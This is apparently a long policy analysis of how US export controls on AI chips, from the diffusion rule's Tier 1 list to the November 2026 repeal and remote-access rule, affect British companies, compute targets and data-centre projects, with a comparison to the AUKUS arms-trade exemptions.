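In February 2026, Christy of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that officials had tentatively restarted work, beginning with civil nuclear technology and a summit on fusion. Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial by late October. The two sides had not settled their disputes over online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users.

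Washington had by then threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries with digital services taxes. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported in August that the administration called the threat "not a bluff" and that Britain was willing to reconsider its tax. Kirkwood adds that Andy Burnham's new government apparently meant to keep the tax until an international one could replace it.

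The two defence ministries have started a separate partnership. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes work on protecting critical infrastructure and on autonomous systems that British and American forces can use together. The partnership has little bearing on whether a British cloud company can buy processors.

### Britain's compute targets

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an independent report for Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), came out on 13 January 2025, the day the diffusion rule took effect. In its response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government accepted the recommendation to expand "sovereign compute capacity by at least 20x by 2030".

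It applied this target to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out a plan to raise their combined power from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", at a cost of more than £1 billion. One exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. Up to £750 million more is to fund a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, for scientific simulation and AI.

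The government's target for all AI data centres, most of them private, is much larger. In an evidence annex to the roadmap, DSIT (2025) expected development areas called AI Growth Zones to help provide at least 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030. The consultancy McKinsey, which modelled demand for DSIT, projected that Britain could otherwise be 5 gigawatts short by then. In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, the Tony Blair Institute judged in July 2025 that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 gigawatts at the pace it was then building.

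### What arrived and what did not

The first phase of the AI Research Resource consists of two existing public supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn. The UK government's January 2026 progress report, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, lists the launch of Isambard-AI and the designation of five AI Growth Zones among the plan's achievements.

Tier 1 status cannot have helped these supercomputers much. In July 2025 DSIT wrote that the resource was providing access to thousands of new chips and that researchers had been using many of them for the previous six months. The chips they had been using must have reached Britain before 15 May 2025, when sellers were due to start complying with the worldwide licence requirement.

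Much of the private computing power had been promised but not yet delivered. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside the technology deal, most of it for AI infrastructure. Washington had said four months earlier that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, so the loss of Tier 1 status evidently did not deter them. But two of the best-known projects have since had problems.

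OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. The plan was for 8,000 AI chips at sites in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and gave no date for resuming. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The regulation in question was British regulation on the use of copyrighted work in AI. Bloomberg also noted that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before a stock market listing, which may have mattered as much as conditions in Britain.

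Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips at a site in Loughton, Essex, according to *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (Radar Digital, 2026). The press called it Britain's largest AI supercomputer, and Microsoft was to be the main customer. Early in October 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the electricity grid could not supply enough power. Microsoft pulled out later that month. *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (Slashdot, 2026), drawing on The Register, reported that the site might not get enough power until the early or mid-2030s, and that Nscale had no other publicly announced customer for it. Nscale is looking for ways to continue the project.

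The reported causes are electricity prices, the grid, copyright law and OpenAI's finances, not US licensing. Tier 1 status would not have connected Loughton to the grid any sooner. Local opposition is another obstacle. Kirkwood writes that the British public largely opposes the building programme that the technology deal depends on.

American policy could still hold back the building of data centres in Britain. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that American companies could build data centres in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. If he imposed such a tax without exempting allies, Britain would suffer more than most, because American companies made most of the large pledges to build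 there. Even the diffusion rule's 50 per cent limit on chips abroad had left them room to build a great deal in Britain.

### British plans measured against the Tier 2 cap

The potential value of Tier 1 status depends on how Britain would have fared without it. If BIS had put Britain in Tier 2, ordinary licences would have covered at most 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

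The private projects use newer chips. By the CSIS conversion, 13,000 GB300s have about the same TPP as 50,000 H100s, which makes each GB300 worth about 60,800 TPP. For Loughton this gives:

23,040 × 60,800 ≈ 1,400 million TPP

The table treats the Stargate UK chips as GB300s too. If OpenAI had chosen the B200, an earlier chip, the totals for that project would be about 40 per cent lower.

Converting the public target to TPP requires assumptions, because DSIT's explanation of an AI exaFLOPS does not specify the size of the numbers or whether the rate assumes sparsity. Nvidia's headline AI figures usually refer to 8-bit numbers and assume sparsity, which doubles the rate. On that basis, 420 exaFLOPS is a dense rate of 210 exaFLOPS, or 210 million trillion operations a second, and multiplying by 8 bits gives 1,680 million TPP. The table uses this figure, but the true one is twice as high if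 DSIT meant the dense rate.

| Plan | TPP | In H100s | Multiple of the basic allocation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource, 2025 | 84 million | about 5,300 | 0.1 | Installed |
| AI Research Resource, 2030 target | 1,680 million | about 106,000 | 2.1 | Planned |
| Stargate UK, first 8,000 chips | 486 million | about 31,000 | 0.6 | Paused |
| Stargate UK, 31,000 chips | 1,885 million | about 119,000 | 2.4 | Paused |
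| Loughton | 1,400 million | about 89,000 | 1.8 | Delayed, main customer gone |

Loughton alone would have exceeded the basic allocation, and together with the first 8,000 chips of Stargate UK it would have exceeded the doubled allocation of 1,580 million TPP. The table leaves out all chips that cloud companies added to their existing British data centres.

A rough calculation from prices supports this. DSIT put the cost of an H100 at up to £36,000, so an allocation of 50,000 would have cost about £1.8 billion. At that price, a tenth of the £31 billion that companies pledged would have bought about 86,000 H100s.

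But the cap would not have stopped these projects, because chips for validated end users did not count towards it. A company with national validated end user status could have installed about 100,000 H100s in Britain by the end of 2025, enough for Loughton, and about 120,000 by early 2026, just enough for the full Stargate UK. Nscale was involved in both projects. If it had owned all the chips, it would have needed a limit of about 208,000 H100s, which it would have had by the third quarter of 2026.

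Microsoft could also have used universal status, which was open to American companies wherever they built. But the 7 per cent limit for any single country outside Tier 1 would then have applied to Britain. If Microsoft had owned the Loughton chips, it would have needed the equivalent of nearly 1.3 million H100s worldwide to stay within the limit, and more if it already had AI chips elsewhere in Britain.

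Tier 1 status would therefore have saved the big companies compliance work more than it would have increased their chip supply. At Loughton, Nscale could have signed one AIA certificate, which the seller would have sent to BIS. In Tier 2 it would have had to meet the security and reporting conditions for validated end users. Those conditions are manageable for a company building a cluster of 23,040 top-end chips, but they would have been harder for a British start-up that wanted 5,000 H100s. That order was too large for the small-order exception and perhaps too small to justify the expense of validation, so the start-up would have had to compete for a share of the country allocation.

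Similarly, the public supercomputers of 2025 would have fitted easily within the allocation, but to reach 420 exaFLOPS the government would have to add about 1,600 million TPP, slightly more than even the doubled allocation. BIS set no allocation beyond 2027, so it might have raised the limit in time. The government also plans to rent some of the capacity from cloud companies, which could have obtained validated status.

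Six gigawatts of capacity could run far more chips than any country allocation allowed. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double an H100's 700 watts, it could run about 4.3 million H100s, or 86 times the basic allocation. To fill it, more than a dozen validated companies would have had to build in Britain, each at its 2027 maximum of 320,000. AI-ready capacity measures buildings and power, and owners may not fill all of it with chips, but Britain would still have depended heavily on a few approved companies to meet the target.

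The table also omits a political disadvantage. Without Tier 1 status, Britain would have had to negotiate to double its allocation, and perhaps to let companies gain national validated status, with the administration that suspended the technology deal over food standards and digital regulation. Tier 1 status required no such negotiation and would have made it harder to draw chips into the dispute. This may have been its greatest value to Britain, though BIS could still have changed the list on its own.

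### Nscale's chips in Portugal

The limits on foreign building would have affected British cloud companies even with Britain in Tier 1. Nscale's 2025 contract with Microsoft reportedly placed about 12,600 of some 200,000 chips in Portugal, a Tier 2 country. As a UVEU, Nscale could have kept no more than 7 per cent of its computing power there. If the contract covered all its chips, and they were all of one type:

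12,600 ÷ 200,000 = 6.3 per cent

That is within the limit, with room for another 1,400 chips in Portugal. The margin is thin, however. If the 200,000 included the 23,040 chips for Loughton, and Nscale never installed those, the share would rise:

12,600 ÷ 176,960 = 7.1 per cent

A shortage of grid power in Essex would then have put Nscale about 230 chips over the limit. The contract's total is a round number, so the true share could be slightly higher or lower. Any AI chips Nscale owned outside the contract would also count, and would lower the share if they were in Tier 1 countries.

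The order of delivery would also have mattered. BIS measured the shares by the chips a company owned, so chips on order presumably did not count. Nscale would have needed about 167,000 chips elsewhere before it could have had all 12,600 in Portugal. As a UVEU, a young company could not have opened its Portuguese site first.

All this assumes that Nscale owns the chips and rents them to Microsoft. If Microsoft owns them, BIS would have measured the 12,600 chips against Microsoft's much larger worldwide stock, and the 7 per cent limit would hardly have constrained it unless it already had many chips in Portugal. Nscale would still have needed UVEU status to run them. Microsoft, as an American company, would also have had to count its chips in Portugal and Britain towards the 50 per cent it could keep abroad.

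Nscale could have brought the chips into Portugal in two other ways. The first was under ordinary licences. If the chips are GB300s, 12,600 of them come to about 766 million TPP, or 97 per cent of Portugal's basic allocation for three years, so ordinary licences could have covered them only if almost nobody else in Portugal had applied for one. The second was as a national validated end user in Portugal. With that status, Nscale could have installed the chips from the second quarter of 2025, when the limit reached 60,000 H100s, regardless of what it owned elsewhere. This would have been the safest choice because Nscale's other sites might be late.

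The tiers would also have restricted what Nscale could do with chips that Loughton could not power. It could have sent them to Norway, another Tier 1 country, under AIA, but sending them to Portugal would have raised Portugal's share to about 18 per cent, well over the UVEU limit. Because BIS is not enforcing the rule, a British-owned company in this position can move its chips to whichever of the two countries has spare electricity.

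## The November 2026 repeal and the rules that now apply to Britain

BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule, effective 19 November 2026, as part of an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, whose main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries. BIS says on its website that the changes "formalize the rescission" it announced in May 2025. Until the repeal, a seller shipping H100s to a British university relied on an instruction to enforcement staff. Now the regulations themselves no longer require a licence for that sale.

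### What BIS removed and what it kept

The most detailed list of deletions is in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed reports that BIS removed AIA, the small-order exception and supplement no. 5 to part 740, which contained the Tier 1 list. BIS also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with requirements for particular destinations. Gayed overstates the repeal by writing that it covered the entire diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the rule, including "a number of license exceptions".

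UVEU status must have ended too, because only companies based in Tier 1 could hold it and the list that defined Tier 1 no longer exists. It is less clear whether the older authorisation for data centres, from October 2024, survived. Gayed says in one place that the whole framework for validated data centres was deleted, and in another that only its caps were.

BIS also ended the control on model weights. According to Gayed, it removed the 4E091 entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the warning sign under which cloud companies were expected to question foreign customers about large training runs. A London laboratory can therefore give the Polish health ministry a copy of a large closed model without US permission.

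Two parts of the diffusion rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which should be most useful in places such as Malaysia, where a licence is now normally required.

The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which matters more to Britain. Under that rule, a chip made in Taiwan for a British-owned company in London is still subject to the EAR, even though the seller needs no licence to send it. BIS can therefore regulate what happens to the chip afterwards, and its new control on data centres depends on that power.

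### Where chips need a licence

BIS restored the earlier licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The United Arab Emirates may be a special case, because the Commerce Department announced in July 2026 that it was easing export controls for that country.

BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five had been in Tier 1, but the 2023 controls had not required a licence for them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that they posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

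Britain is in neither group, so British-owned companies can again buy any number of AI chips for ordinary use at home without a licence or a certificate. As in December 2024, this is because Britain is not on a list of countries of concern, and Polish and Swiss companies can do the same. So can the London subsidiary of an Indian company, which could not use AIA, but a Chinese company's subsidiary still needs a licence. BIS (2026) told exporters in May to keep seeking licences for such buyers wherever they were, and it would make little sense to drop that duty in a rule meant to stop the same companies from renting chips.

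The table compares the diffusion rule with the present position for a British-owned company.

| Activity | Diffusion rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying H100s for use in Britain | AIA, with a signed certificate | No licence |
| Sending H100s to its own site in Poland or Portugal | Small-order exception, validated status or a licence | No licence |
| Sending H100s to its own site in Singapore or Brazil | Small-order exception, validated status or a licence | Licence |
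| Sending H100s to its own site in Saudi Arabia | Small-order exception, validated status or a licence | Licence |
| Renting chips in Britain to a Swiss company to train a very large model | Permission from BIS, if the chips came under AIA | No licence |
| Renting 1,000 H100s in Britain to a Chinese-owned company to run finished models | No licence | Licence |
| Selling the weights of a large closed model to a Polish company | Licence with a presumption of denial | No licence |

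Nscale can now move chips from Essex to Portugal without any limit on the share of its chips held there. The British university that wanted to give its old H100s to a Brazilian research partner once needed permission because of its AIA certificate, and still needs a licence now because the chips are going to Brazil. It could give them to a Polish partner without a licence.

In principle the repeal applies only from 19 November. A seller that shipped H100s to London without a certificate between May 2025 and that date still depends on the non-enforcement policy for those sales, though a penalty now looks even less likely.

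### Renting chips to Chinese-owned customers

For years, BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 without a licence could therefore rent one in London. Wiley concludes that the new rule considerably restricts this kind of access but still allows some of it.

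BIS did so by regulating the chips and not the rental itself. Under a new section of the EAR, 744.24, anyone sending AI chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, which includes China. The power is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP:

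12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With Nvidia's newer GB300s, the limit is only about 200 chips. The rule applies equally to British, American and other owners of data centres in Britain.

BIS said the control was meant to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models. But Morrison Foerster describes a test based on computing power and the customer's ownership, not on how the customer uses the chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore covers customers who are far from being able to train a frontier model, as well as those who only run finished ones. The control has an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show a user.

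The diffusion rule, by contrast, had restricted only the training of very large models, but that restriction covered every customer based outside Tier 1. A British company can now deal freely with Swiss, Indian and Brazilian customers, but has much less freedom with Chinese ones.

#### What a British operator has to know

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter, or whoever transfers the chips, knows at the time. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if someone deliberately fails to look at the facts. A seller therefore can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask who a data centre's customers are. Johnson quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership.

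The rule also applies to chips a data centre already has. Under the EAR, a transfer within a country includes a change in an item's use, even if the item never moves. Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers a later change from permitted use to providing access above the limit, whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original sale. A British cloud company that bought 5,000 H100s for German customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned customer.

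A company also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into foreign-made equipment. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small proportion of controlled American content, but the exemption does not apply to someone who knows of the prohibited use.

The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, whose networks share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as a single whole. Suppose a British company rents Chinese-owned customers 400 H100s in a London data centre and another 400 in a Norwegian one. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is well within the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the company needs a licence. The word "aggregate" in the rule suggests that BIS would also add together the chips used by different Chinese-owned customers.

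Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Read literally, the control covers all chips sent to a data centre that exceeds the limit, including chips meant for other customers. Nscale, for example, planned a site in Loughton with 23,040 GB300s. Renting about 200 of them, less than 1 per cent, to a Chinese-owned company could mean that every later delivery there needs a licence.

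#### The 90-day period

Some data centres were already above the limit when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue serving those customers. Otherwise, in the rule's words, they will "face future export restrictions". (A separate provision gives 30 days' grace to certain shipments that were already on their way.)

That wording suggests BIS would cut off an operator's supply of new chips instead of fining it for past rentals, which BIS's advisory opinions had treated as lawful. But an operator cannot be sure of this, because Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. The 90 days may also be too short to get an answer from BIS. In September 2025, current and former officials described a long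 backlog of licence applications. A British operator facing a similar wait today would have to decide, before hearing from BIS, whether to drop a paying customer.

### The preference for American companies

In the five added countries, the licence requirement excludes companies based in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, but the exporter must report sales made under this exclusion to BIS. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026.

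A British cloud company that wants to open a data centre in Singapore needs a licence for its chips, but an American company does not. No comparable exclusion exists for companies from Britain or any other ally. The test is ownership, so a London start-up with a site in Singapore would qualify for the American exclusion if an American group took it over.

The diffusion rule had treated British and American companies almost alike in these countries. Both could apply for UVEU status, with the same limits on what they built there, but only American companies then had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. The November rule removes that requirement and leaves British companies to apply for licences.

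The British company might now end up with more chips in Malaysia than the diffusion rule would have allowed. Under that rule, as a UVEU with 60,000 H100s at home, it could have installed only about 4,500 there. It now needs a licence even for a small order, but no country allocation or percentage limits what BIS can approve. Unlike its American competitor, however, it must wait for BIS's decision before it can promise customers a delivery date.

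Commercial policy explains the difference better than security does. BIS does have a security argument, since US investigators can easily reach American companies and their staff, and the monthly reports will show BIS where the chips are. But BIS could ask for the same reports on British-owned sites, and in January 2025 it had considered companies from Britain and the other Tier 1 countries suitable for UVEU status, so the risk of diversion does not explain why those companies now get no exclusion at all. In 2025 Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre, and the November rule turns a weaker version of that idea into law for five countries. Gayed, who was presenting Nvidia as an investment, welcomed the exclusion for favouring American companies over foreign competitors in fast-growing cloud markets.

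A British company that does not need to own the chips can avoid the licence by renting computing power in Singapore from an American cloud company. That would suit a bank or a software firm, but a British cloud company would become a customer of the businesses it is trying to compete with.

#### British chip designers

The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories that make advanced chips, and the companies that package and test them, must presume that certain designs are data-centre chips of the 3A090.a class unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". They can overcome this presumption in several ways, but Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has narrowed these options depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. British designers counted as authorised without applying until 13 April 2026. If a British designer did not apply for approval by then,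 its factory may ask for more evidence about its chips, or for a licence.

### Why the rule came in November

The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported for the Associated Press that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

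The scandal may explain why BIS released the rule when it did, but it hardly explains the rule itself. The text BIS released on 16 November was 132 pages long, too much to write in a week, and Wiley called it "long-awaited". Officials had also been under pressure since May, when the paper about Chinese subsidiaries buying Nvidia's best chips circulated in Washington. Morrison Foerster says observers expected Congress to examine the administration's handling of chip diversion closely.

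BIS administers the EAR and would normally be expected to write its own amendments, but its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the body that coordinates security policy for the president (BIS, 2026). BIS gave no reason for the arrangement. The Commerce Department's draft of early 2026 had failed after White House officials disowned it, which was much less likely to happen to a rule that the National Security Council had helped write. The officials who decide the terms of Britain's access to American chips may therefore not work at BIS, or even at Commerce.

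### Objections and the comment period

The strongest complaints came from Asia. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Malaysia has more at stake than most countries because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rules treat data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who was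 importing the chips, and asked the United States for a list of names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a harder line on ownership. He told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said these conditions meant that chips American companies made in Malaysia could go only to the United States, but the November rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, concerns chips going to or within Malaysia. He may have had a separate negotiation in mind. His distinction does not help a British investor in Malaysia, because Washington decides whether the investor needs a licence.

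BIS answered some of this in advance, saying in its press release that the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes and that the rule brought remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. This is a fair defence of the data centre control, because a ban on selling a chip to a Chinese company achieves little if the company can rent the same chip in London. The defence does not address the exclusion for American companies.

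BIS did not consult the public beforehand. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip that step. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies use their comments to question the 12 million TPP limit and how BIS adds up linked sites. A British cloud company could also ask BIS to extend the exclusion in the five countries to companies based in allied countries.

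The 90 days for operators already above the limit end 29 days after comments close, so any change would have to come quickly to help them. BIS can leave the rule as it is indefinitely. The diffusion rule was also an interim final rule, and BIS never issued a final version.

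## How well US technology privileges for Britain survive a change of administration

A British-owned company can buy as many H100s for use in Britain today as it could in December 2024, still without a licence. The change of administration in January 2025 therefore did not reduce its access to these chips at home. But Tier 1 status also promised an advantage over countries outside the tier, some rights for British companies building abroad, and rules that investors could plan around.

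### What happened to each part of the privilege

The change of administration did not reduce British companies' access to chips at home. None of the main chip rules since 2022 limited how many chips a British-owned company could buy for ordinary use in Britain, and the AIA certificate, the heaviest burden on such a purchase, never became compulsory in practice. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

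The rule gave Britain almost no practical advantage over other countries. Until May 2025, a Polish company could order chips as freely as a British one because the caps on Tier 2 countries had not yet taken effect. At most, Britain may have gained the interest of investors who expected the caps to last, but nobody knows how many there were.

Britain now has a smaller advantage over Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries for which the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences in November 2026. Poland and Switzerland share this advantage. The Gulf deals and the Bureau's softer line on certain sales to China have also narrowed the gap by easing other countries' access to US technology.

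British companies building abroad did worse, because they lost the chance to get universal validated status and don't get the exclusion that American companies now have in those five countries. The diffusion rule also aimed to help American companies. *The US AI Diffusion Rule*, from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, describes the rule's percentage limits on foreign building as a balance between helping US companies export and preventing a rapid build-up of frontier AI in Tier 2 countries. But under that rule, British companies could apply for the same validated status as American ones.

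The main loss was predictability. Within two years, a seller shipping to London relied first on the absence of any licence requirement, then on an instruction to enforcement staff, and then on a formal repeal. In between, officials drafted and abandoned a new worldwide licensing system. Because a data centre takes years to plan and build, its owners have to allow for proposed rules that might take effect before the chips are delivered.

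Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can add any country to the five after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warns that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Commerce could use either power against Britain if enough chips leaked through it. Even specialists did not foresee how officials would produce the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

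Past purchases also carry some legal risk. Pillsbury pointed out in May 2026 that Washington has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a seller that sent H100s to London in June 2025 without a certificate could in theory face a case until June 2030. The firm also mentioned General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to resell, move or service an item they know was previously exported in violation of the rules. This could expose a British company that bought such chips second-hand. A penalty is very unlikely, but a bank lending money against the chips might still ask about the risk.

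### Why the legal form matters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, gives the power to control exports to the president, who must exercise it mainly through Commerce. According to GAO, the Act allows Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. Officials choose which chips and countries the controls cover and which exceptions apply. Congress did not require them to favour Britain, and it exempted most of their work under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal regulations in court.

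Britain's Tier 1 status depended on a list in a US regulation, with no treaty or promise to Britain behind it. The AIA certificate bound British buyers for as long as they owned the chips, but BIS made no commitment in return. Section 740.2 of the EAR lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice.

BIS can also issue rules before taking public comment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) explains that BIS issued its three key chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules partly to stop buyers from stockpiling during a comment period. That is a good reason to act quickly when the aim is to keep chips from China. But BIS can use the same procedure to grant or withdraw an ally's privileges, without the warning a comment period would give.

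An order not to enforce is weaker still, because it leaves the rule in place. BIS could have used a more orderly method, a stay published in the Federal Register. It did so in November 2025 for a different interim final rule, which extended some restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set a start date and an end date, 9 November 2026, unless BIS extended it. Exporters under the diffusion rule had only a press release, which set no end date and did not change the regulations.

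GAO's decision of May 2026 said the order had suspended eligibility for licence exceptions as well as the licensing and reporting duties. This did not harm British buyers, who did not need exceptions from requirements that the US was not enforcing. But it means that, in GAO's view, a press release had set aside rights as well as burdens.

Congress could have done little about it. Pillsbury explains that a resolution striking down an agency's action needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump was very unlikely to sign one against his own administration. Senator Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, which publicized the decision but gave it no legal force.

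The table compares the instruments on which a British buyer might rely.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | Remedy for Britain or a British buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, such as the Tier 1 list | BIS, or the president acting through it | On publication, without prior comment | Comments afterwards, and little prospect in court |
| Order not to enforce a rule | The official who gave it, or a successor | At once | A defence against penalties for sales already made |
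| Memorandum, such as the Technology Prosperity Deal | Either government | At once by suspension, or after 180 days if they cannot agree a withdrawal date | Diplomatic protest |
| Contract to buy chips | The parties under its terms, though Washington can block delivery | As fast as BIS can issue a rule | Possibly damages from the seller, but nothing from Washington for a change in the law |
| Statute | Congress with the president's signature, or by overriding a veto | Usually months or years | Officials must follow it until Congress changes it |

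A contract is the only one of these that a British company could ordinarily enforce itself, but it does not bind the US government. Contracts for controlled goods commonly excuse a seller that cannot lawfully deliver. A long-term supply agreement with Nvidia may protect a British buyer from a shortage or from another customer's larger order, but not from a new licence requirement.

### The AUKUS exemptions

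Britain has one American technology privilege backed by statute, which comes through AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The State Department controls exports of American defence goods under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are generally stricter than the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Before 2024, a company in any of the three countries usually needed a licence to send such goods, or technical information about them, to a partner in another.

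Congress changed this in the defence authorisation act for 2024, which added section 38(l) to the Arms Export Control Act. If the administration certified that Australia and Britain met the statute's conditions, the State Department had to create an exemption for them. The State Department (2024) created the exemption in an interim final rule published on 20 August, which also introduced faster licensing for Australia, Britain and Canada.

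There are four main conditions. The goods must stay within the United States, Britain and Australia. Each party must be an eligible American company, a national government body, or a British or Australian organisation that both its own government and the US government have vetted as an "Authorized User". The item must not be on an Excluded Technology List, and the sale must be below the value at which the State Department has to notify Congress. If a British company later wants to send the item to Poland, it needs American permission, much as it would have for an H100 bought under AIA.

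The AUKUS arrangement also required action by Britain. Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) describes a matching 22-page British open general licence that lets authorised users ship certain military and dual-use goods among the three AUKUS countries. The terms for British users also rest on a separate agreement between the British and US governments. Tier 1 status had no equivalent of the British licence or the agreement.

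#### What the exemption leaves out

Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade* describes the exemption as covering most commercial defence trade among the partners. However, the list of exclusions is long and includes much missile technology, classified equipment for attacking satellites, some anti-tamper technology and certain technical data on submersible vessels. One company or trade body told the State Department that excluding the submersible data would disrupt AUKUS projects themselves. The department kept the exclusion so that it could continue to review such transfers individually.

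Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* notes that officials had already removed some technology from the list after publishing their first proposal in May 2024. They also dropped the requirement for a special certificate when companies transferred significant military equipment or classified items.

The department later checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against the list and found that the list would have barred about 18 per cent of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, while the statute allows 30 days for applications connected with agreements between governments and 45 for the rest. The 18 per cent may overstate how much trade the list excludes, because companies already using the exemption no longer send in requests.

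#### Whether the exemption survived

The exemption outlasted the Biden administration and grew under Trump. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), published on 30 December, made the interim rule final and described it as supporting an order Trump had signed in April to speed up foreign defence sales. By then more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. The State Department confirmed that British government departments could use the exemption without joining the list. It also added a second exemption, for companies moving equipment to support the three countries' armed forces, including outside their territory.

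The AUKUS rule is a useful comparison with the diffusion rule, which created Tier 1. The Biden administration issued both as interim final rules, and neither the State Department nor BIS had to consult beforehand. The State Department was exempt because the law treats arms exports as a foreign affairs function. The Trump administration finalized the AUKUS rule after 16 months and repealed most of the diffusion rule after 22.

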